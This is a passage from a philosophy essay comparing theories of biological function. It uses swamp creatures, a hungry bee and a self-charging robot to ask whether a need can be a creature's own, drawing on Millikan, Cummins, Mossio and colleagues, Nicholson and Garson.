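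According to Lalor, Millikan and Neander would disagree, because they think learning can begin only with abilities that evolution has supplied. In Neander's phrase, Swampman can only "replica-learn". Lalor finds this chauvinistic, and he may be right in the case of thoughts about flies. Neander's side has a stronger argument in the case of hunger. The first sip makes the swamp bee more likely to visit clover again only because sugar happens to act as a reward in her brain. Another swamp bee might find salt water rewarding and learn to drink it until it killed her. If learning were enough, her thirst for salt water would be working perfectly, and we couldn't call it a mistake on evolutionary grounds because she has no evolutionary history.

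Butlin holds that agency requires a history of learning, and he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Under his conditions, an ordinary bee on her first flight has no goals either, so she and a swamp bee would differ only in whether their hunger has a function.

### Functions and feelings

The claim that a swamp creature's states have no functions is different from the claim that it feels nothing. In their passages on these creatures, Davidson denies that Swampman has thoughts and Millikan denies that the double has beliefs, hopes or fears, but neither mentions sensations such as hunger or pain. Lalor explicitly sets experience aside. He offers only a hunch about a stranger case, that a Swampman who flits from planet to planet too quickly to complete a single act of perception would experience nothing.

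Dretske did hold the stronger view. He thought that experiences are a kind of representation, and that the senses can represent something only if natural selection gave them the function of providing information about it. A new swamp creature's senses have no such function, so on his view it has no experiences. Michael Tye, who also explains experience by representation, tried to avoid this result. Lalor reports that Tye proposed that some of Swampman's states have sensory content from the start, because under the best conditions they would vary with things around him. Lalor objects that the same state might vary with cracks in one environment and with shadows in another, and that Tye needs some further fact to settle which conditions are best.

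Theories that tie feeling to a mechanism, such as Klein and Barron's, avoid this problem. The swamp bee's brain works exactly like an ordinary bee's, so if ordinary bees feel hungry, she does too, whether or not her hunger has a function yet. Dretske would have to say that she feels nothing on her first flight to the clover, even though her behavior and brain are indistinguishable from those of the forager she duplicates.

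## Functions fixed by the present system

If the swamp bee can fail on her first flight, the standard she fails to meet must come from what she is like at that moment. Several theories of function base such a standard on what a part now does for the system that contains it, regardless of ancestry, design or training.

Cummins's theory is the most permissive of these. We choose a capacity of some larger system that we want to explain, and a part's function is whatever it contributes to that capacity. Hunger contributes to a bee's capacity to stay in the air, so the swamp bee's hunger has this function from the first second of the bee's existence. The battery gauge likewise contributes to the robot's capacity to clean every day.

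A problem with Cummins functions is that nothing can malfunction, because they are dispositions and lacking a disposition is not a failure. As Millikan points out, clouds have the Cummins function of producing rain in the rain cycle, but a cloud that drifts away without raining has not broken down. We also cannot work out which capacity to analyse by examining the system. A washing machine cleans clothes, rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room, and we could analyse it for any of these. The robot that keeps its charge at 10 because of a typing error has a good Cummins analysis as a device for keeping a battery nearly empty.

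Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) report in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* that some philosophers who favour this approach accept that the choice depends on assumptions from outside the theory. That may be fine for a physiologist, who already wants to explain how animals stay alive. But if the bee's standard depended on an investigator's interests, it would hardly be the bee's own.

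### Survival and goals

In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that a trait's function depends on survival rather than on the investigator's choice. On their account, a trait has a function when it gives a creature a propensity that improves its chances of surviving in its natural habitat. A propensity can exist without ever being exercised, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. The swamp bee's hunger could therefore have a function even if she never finds a flower, provided that the meadow counts as her natural habitat.

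Mossio and colleagues repeat McLaughlin's objection that, for any effect of a trait, we can imagine circumstances in which that effect would help the creature survive. If an unlikely benefit is enough to make an effect a function, every trait has endlessly many functions. The mutant bee is also a problem, because her circuits give her no propensity to feed in time, so it is hard to see how feeding could be a function that they fail to perform.

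Nanay's modal theory, published in 2010, deals with the mutant by comparing possible situations. Roughly, an effect is a function of a trait if, in the nearest situations where the trait has that effect, it adds to the organism's fitness. The mutant's circuits don't make her feed, but if they did, she would live longer, so feeding is still their function. Nanay thought the selected-effects theory could not sort traits into types without circularity, and his theory doesn't need to sort them. But it may count too many effects as functions. If a bee's buzzing frightened spiders, that would presumably help her, so frightening spiders could be a function of buzzing even if buzzing has never frightened a spider.

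Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2017 that a function is a stable contribution by a trait or an artefact to an organism's goals. All organisms have survival and reproduction as goals, and those with minds can have others. On this theory, the robot's docking has a function because it contributes to the goals of people who want clean floors. This is the contrast people want to draw between the robot and the bee, but it depends on assuming that the bee has goals and the robot doesn't.

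*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) also ties functions to an agent's goals. Nahas traces a long habit, from early behaviourism to modern evolutionary biology, of explaining organisms' purposes by comparing organisms with artefacts. Nahas thinks this is backwards, because artefacts have purposes only through the agents who make and use them. If so, we need to explain what makes a bee an agent without starting from machines.

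### Is natural selection a substitute designer?

In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard raise a similar objection to selected-effects theories. The parts of a watch fit together because someone planned them to. Christensen and Bickhard argue that selected-effects theorists put natural selection in the planner's place and treat an organism as organised because it looks as if someone had planned it. But this explains at most how organisation gets from a plan into a thing, not what organisation is. Selection also can act only on organisms that are already organised.

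The complaint fits Dennett, who compares selection with an engineer, better than it fits Millikan, whose definition mentions only copying and past success. But Christensen and Bickhard have another argument that does apply to her. The first insect with a mutation that made it hungry in time must have benefited from it, or selection would not have favoured the mutation. Yet on Millikan's theory, that insect's hunger had no function. They conclude that the theory presupposes a more basic standard, usefulness, which it cannot explain. Millikan could reply that the mutation only had to increase the number of offspring, which is a fact about causes rather than a standard.

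García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that natural selection is a filter and does no work in the physical sense, so organisms must already have done the work of surviving and reproducing. They suggest defining function as work that an organism does now to counter its own tendency towards disorder.

Christensen and Bickhard's most practical objection concerns how much a failure matters. If we ask only whether selection favoured the trait, a monkey's heart failure and its mild shortsightedness are equally dysfunctional. To judge how serious each is, we have to look at what else in the monkey depends on the failing part. Every cell depends on the heart, whereas a shortsighted monkey may get by with better hearing and attentive companions. Likewise, a bee that gets hungry slightly late has a much smaller problem than one that feels no hunger even as it starves. The objection shows that a history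 of selection leaves out something important about failure, but not that history is irrelevant. Christensen and Bickhard themselves think it has some role in explaining what it is for a part to *have* a function.

### Hunger as part of a circle

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno developed the most detailed theory of this kind, the organizational account. They begin with things that help to maintain themselves. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises wax and draws in fresh air, and without these effects it would go out. They use the term *closure* when a system's activity helps to maintain the conditions on which that activity depends.

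A flame has closure, but its parts have no functions. For a part to have a function, Mossio and colleagues require three things, the first two of which make up the circle:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system is *differentiated*, meaning that it makes distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

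A bee's hunger meets the first condition because it gets her to feed, and the sugar fuels the activities that keep her alive. It meets the second because her body built the feeding circuits as she developed and has to keep supplying and repairing them. She meets the third because she grew the gut that absorbs sugar, the wings that carry her to more of it and the circuits that detect when she is running short.

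On Mossio and colleagues' account, a bee can need something that has no function in her. The sugar in nectar helps to maintain her, but she doesn't make the nectar, so they would call the sugar *useful* rather than functional. They say the same of oxygen and gravity.

The account also makes sense of Wright's idea that a functional part is there because of what it does, without appealing to earlier copies of that part. A bee's hunger leads her to eat, and without food she would die and the circuits that produce her hunger would decay. Her hunger therefore helps explain why she still has it an hour later.

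Mossio and colleagues think the circle also supplies a standard. A bee must behave in certain ways to continue existing, so the conditions of her existence are the norms for her behavior. But an organism can survive without some of its functional parts. Blind people survive by finding other ways to get around, which Mossio and colleagues describe as a shift to a different *regime* of self-maintenance. Similarly, a honeybee whose hunger failed might survive for a while if her nestmates fed her.

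Malfunction is harder to explain. The mutant bee's circuits don't keep her fed, so they seem to fail the first condition and should therefore have no function. Mossio and colleagues answer that we judge an individual as a member of a class of systems with the same kind of organisation. In bees as a class, such circuits keep the animal fed, so the mutant's are defective. Organisation rather than descent defines the class, so the mutant's swamp duplicate also belongs to it, and both laboratories that reported a faulty sugar sensor would be right.

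This verdict is better than Millikan's, but it relies on a class we must be able to identify without already knowing which bees are defective. The account is also less purely about the individual, because what is wrong with one bee now depends partly on how others work. A creature that was the only one of its kind might be impossible to classify as broken.

### The robot's battery and the off switch

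Without its charging routine, the robot would soon stop working but would still exist, so the routine may not meet the first condition. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, points out that a thermostat or a torpedo still exists when someone switches it off, whereas an organism that stops working falls apart. A robot with a flat battery could sit unused for ten years and work again after a charge, while a bee without sugar would die within days.

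Some animals can almost switch off, such as the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that lives in moss. It can dry out until its metabolism is barely detectable and then revive when it gets wet. It would be odd to say the tardigrade has no need of its own for water. So Nicholson's test is probably too strict, and the second condition gives a clearer reason to treat the robot differently.

A factory made the robot's battery gauge and the circuit that runs its charging routine. The robot can't repair either of them, so someone else has to replace them when they wear out. The robot has many different parts, but it also fails the third condition because a differentiated system has to generate its own parts.

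Nicholson uses this contrast to distinguish *extrinsic* from *intrinsic* purposiveness. A machine is extrinsically purposive because it works towards ends that its makers or users impose, while an organism is intrinsically purposive because it acts on its own behalf, to maintain its own organisation. A machine's parts exist before the whole and keep their properties outside it, but an organism's parts depend on the whole to produce and maintain them.

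In one of Nicholson's examples, an embryologist in the 1940s raised newts with different numbers of chromosome sets. More sets made the cells larger, but the kidney ducts stayed about the same size because they contained fewer cells. A cross-section of a duct had five to eight cells in newts with one set, three to five in normal newts with two, and one to three in newts with five. A robot built from fewer, larger parts would not be the same size unless someone redesigned it. The experiment is good evidence that a growing newt regulates its own construction, but regulation alone doesn't show that the newt acts on its own behalf.

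Behaviour is not enough to show this either. In the 1940s and 1950s, pioneers of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, argued that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living one, we should attribute the same kind of purpose to both. Nicholson replies with the example of the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson built in the eighteenth century. The duck ate grain and later appeared to excrete it, and it influenced debates about digestion until an examination showed that the excrement was fake and had been loaded beforehand.

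The charging routine may still have an organizational function in a larger system. Christensen and Bickhard count cities among the systems that generate themselves, and a robot company might qualify too. Suppose it spends its income on making more robots and would close if they stopped docking. Because the company produces a routine that helps keep it going, docking would have a function, but the system it helped maintain would be the company. The robot's need could then be borrowed in another sense, one that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

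### A robot that rebuilds itself

We could give the robot more control over its own upkeep. At first it might only replace a worn gauge with a factory spare, so it would maintain itself but not produce the gauge. Later versions might make gauges from scrap metal, using tools that they also made and repaired. Eventually the robot would build its own charging circuit, and it would have to keep charging to go on renewing that circuit.

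At that point the drive to recharge would meet all three conditions. It would not matter that an engineer built the first circuit, just as it does not matter that another bee laid the egg a bee came from. Mossio and colleagues think everything known to have functions is alive, but they leave open whether something non-living could have them.

The robot could then fail by a standard that its engineer did not set. If she deliberately chose a charge of 10 but the repair tools need at least 30, the robot would do exactly what she wanted while it slowly fell apart. An ordinary robot at 10 would be faulty only by the standards of the people who make or use it, but this one would also be failing to maintain itself.

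There is no obvious point at which the robot's parts begin to have functions. If it renewed its gauge but not its processor, the gauge would have a function, while the processor would only be useful to it, as oxygen is to a bee. Bruckner's self-driving car, Tessler, is somewhere in between because it still relies on a garage for new parts.

The same reasoning applies to designed organisms. Nicholson thinks that a living thing engineered from scratch would act by its own norms, as long as it maintained and regenerated itself once it existed. In 2010 researchers put a synthetic copy of a natural genome into a cell stripped of its own, but Nicholson did not count this as making an organism, since the cell already existed. If engineers did build a whole bacterium, its membrane would have a function for the same reason an ordinary bacterium's does. Moosavi needed some way to distinguish that membrane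 from the robot's battery gauge, and a plausible one is that the bacterium makes its own membrane, whereas the robot doesn't make its gauge.

On most versions of the account, the swamp bee has functions at once, because her circuits are already part of a system that feeds, repairs and renews itself. Although lightning made the circuits, her body starts maintaining them immediately, and Nicholson's proviso about designed organisms could cover her as well. Garson (2017) notes in *Against Organizational Functions* that the versions differ about time. Christensen and Bickhard look at what a part contributes to the system's future, whereas McLaughlin requires that it has already contributed something. On McLaughlin's version, the swamp bee would have no functions until her first meal, much as Shea thought.

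On all of these versions, finding its charger is not enough to give the swamp robot functions, because it still can't make or repair its parts. This would justify the feeling that the swamp bee needs her sugar in a way that the swamp robot doesn't need its charge. The difference lies in how they are organised, so it would remain if engineers had built the bee and the robot had somehow evolved without the ability to repair itself.

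### Flames, hurricanes and panic attacks

A theory that bases standards on self-maintenance must avoid attributing them to every self-maintaining system. Requiring differentiation excludes flames, because although a flame heats and vaporises its fuel and draws in air, it has no separate structures for these jobs. The requirement also excludes a stick held in place by its own backwash.

Hurricanes are a less clear case, and they suggest that differentiation is a matter of degree. Mossio and colleagues group them with flames, but a mature storm has a ring of rising moist air around its eye and a layer of air flowing outwards high above, which seem to help sustain it in different ways. A defender of the grouping could say that these are only parts of one circulation of air, but by the same reasoning a bee's gut and blood might be only parts of one circulation of sugar.

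On Mossio and colleagues' account, some very simple systems can have functions, though perhaps the weather cannot. In their example, a chemical that only makes copies of itself has no functions. But if some of the copies begin to produce a membrane that holds in raw materials, both the chemical and the membrane acquire functions.

Garson's counterexample is panic disorder. Someone feels light-headed in a yoga posture, mistakes this for the start of a heart attack and becomes increasingly afraid until she has a panic attack. Afterwards she watches her body more closely, which makes another attack more likely. She also avoids the posture, so she never learns that it is harmless. The false belief, the vigilance and the attacks all sustain one another in different ways. Garson argues that they should therefore all have functions under the three conditions. Yet clinicians almost universally describe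 the disorder as involving dysfunction.

Defenders could restrict functions to parts that help maintain a whole organism, which panic attacks typically don't. Garson replies that this would defeat the purpose of a general theory of systems, and that defenders also want to find functions in ecosystems. Defenders could also accept that the parts of the disorder have functions of their own, just as parts of a tumour can have functions that harm the patient. Garson agrees about tumours, but only because cancer cells compete and multiply, so selection favours some over others. Nothing similar seems to happen in panic disorder.

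A better defence is to insist on the second condition. Panic may produce more vigilance, but it doesn't build the nerve cells involved or supply their energy. The person's body does both, so the relevant system is the person, and panic attacks don't help to maintain her. This seems right, but Mossio and colleagues would have to tighten their wording. They require only that a part be produced and maintained under some constraint from the system, and a habit of fear could be such a constraint.

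The tighter wording would also affect trained robots. A robot that kept learning might keep its habit of docking only because docking continued to work. The habit would then help to sustain itself, much as panic does, but the robot would still not make the circuits that store it.

### Is it good to keep going?

In *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Moosavi draws a different conclusion from Garson's example of panic disorder. She accepts that organs have functions because they help organisms maintain themselves, but she denies that self-maintenance is just the persistence of a causal pattern. She argues that we don't assign functions to the parts of panic disorder because no good comes of it, even though it persists. On her view, we need some idea of what it is for an animal to do well before we can say that a part helps it maintain itself.

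The longest-lived of the fish that Robertson castrated did very well if the standard is persistence, but they failed by the standard of what selection favoured, because they never spawned. The broiler hens are a harder test for the persistence standard, because the rationing that protects their health also keeps them hungry, and survival is clearly not all that matters to a hen.

McLaughlin adds the requirement that a function benefit the system. Garson objects that a scientific theory of function should not rely on unexplained values. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that McLaughlin's account depends on judging persistence to be the only good for a living thing, which is hard to present as a biological discovery.

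Christensen and Bickhard try to do without such a judgement. They point out that a living cell needs a constant supply of energy and falls apart if its processes stop, so it makes a physical difference whether those processes succeed. But it also makes a physical difference whether a flame goes out. Physics can explain why the cell will end if its processes stop, but not why that would be worse. Defenders of the account could settle for norms as thin as Millikan's. The bee's hunger would then have a standard that comes from her own organisation, and whether meeting it was good for her would be a separate question.

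Even a minimal standard of persistence excludes some obvious functions. Spawning doesn't maintain a salmon, and a honeybee's sting may kill her. Mossio and colleagues admit that reproductive traits have no function for the individual, but suggest that they help to maintain a larger system of successive generations. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) develops this idea. Holt doubts that the account can cover cells that destroy themselves for the good of the body. She recommends counting a trait as functional if it either maintains the system it belongs to or helps to produce other systems of the same type.

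Holt also rejects the claim that all purposes in living things are intrinsic, because organisms often work for one another. A well-fed honeybee that flies out for pollen is hard to classify using Nicholson's distinction. Nicholson remarks that it is hard to decide whether an insect colony is a group of organisms or a single one. If it is a single organism, the need for pollen is the colony's, and the worker is a part that helps meet it. The worker still has to eat to maintain her own body, so her hunger could serve two self-maintaining systems at once.
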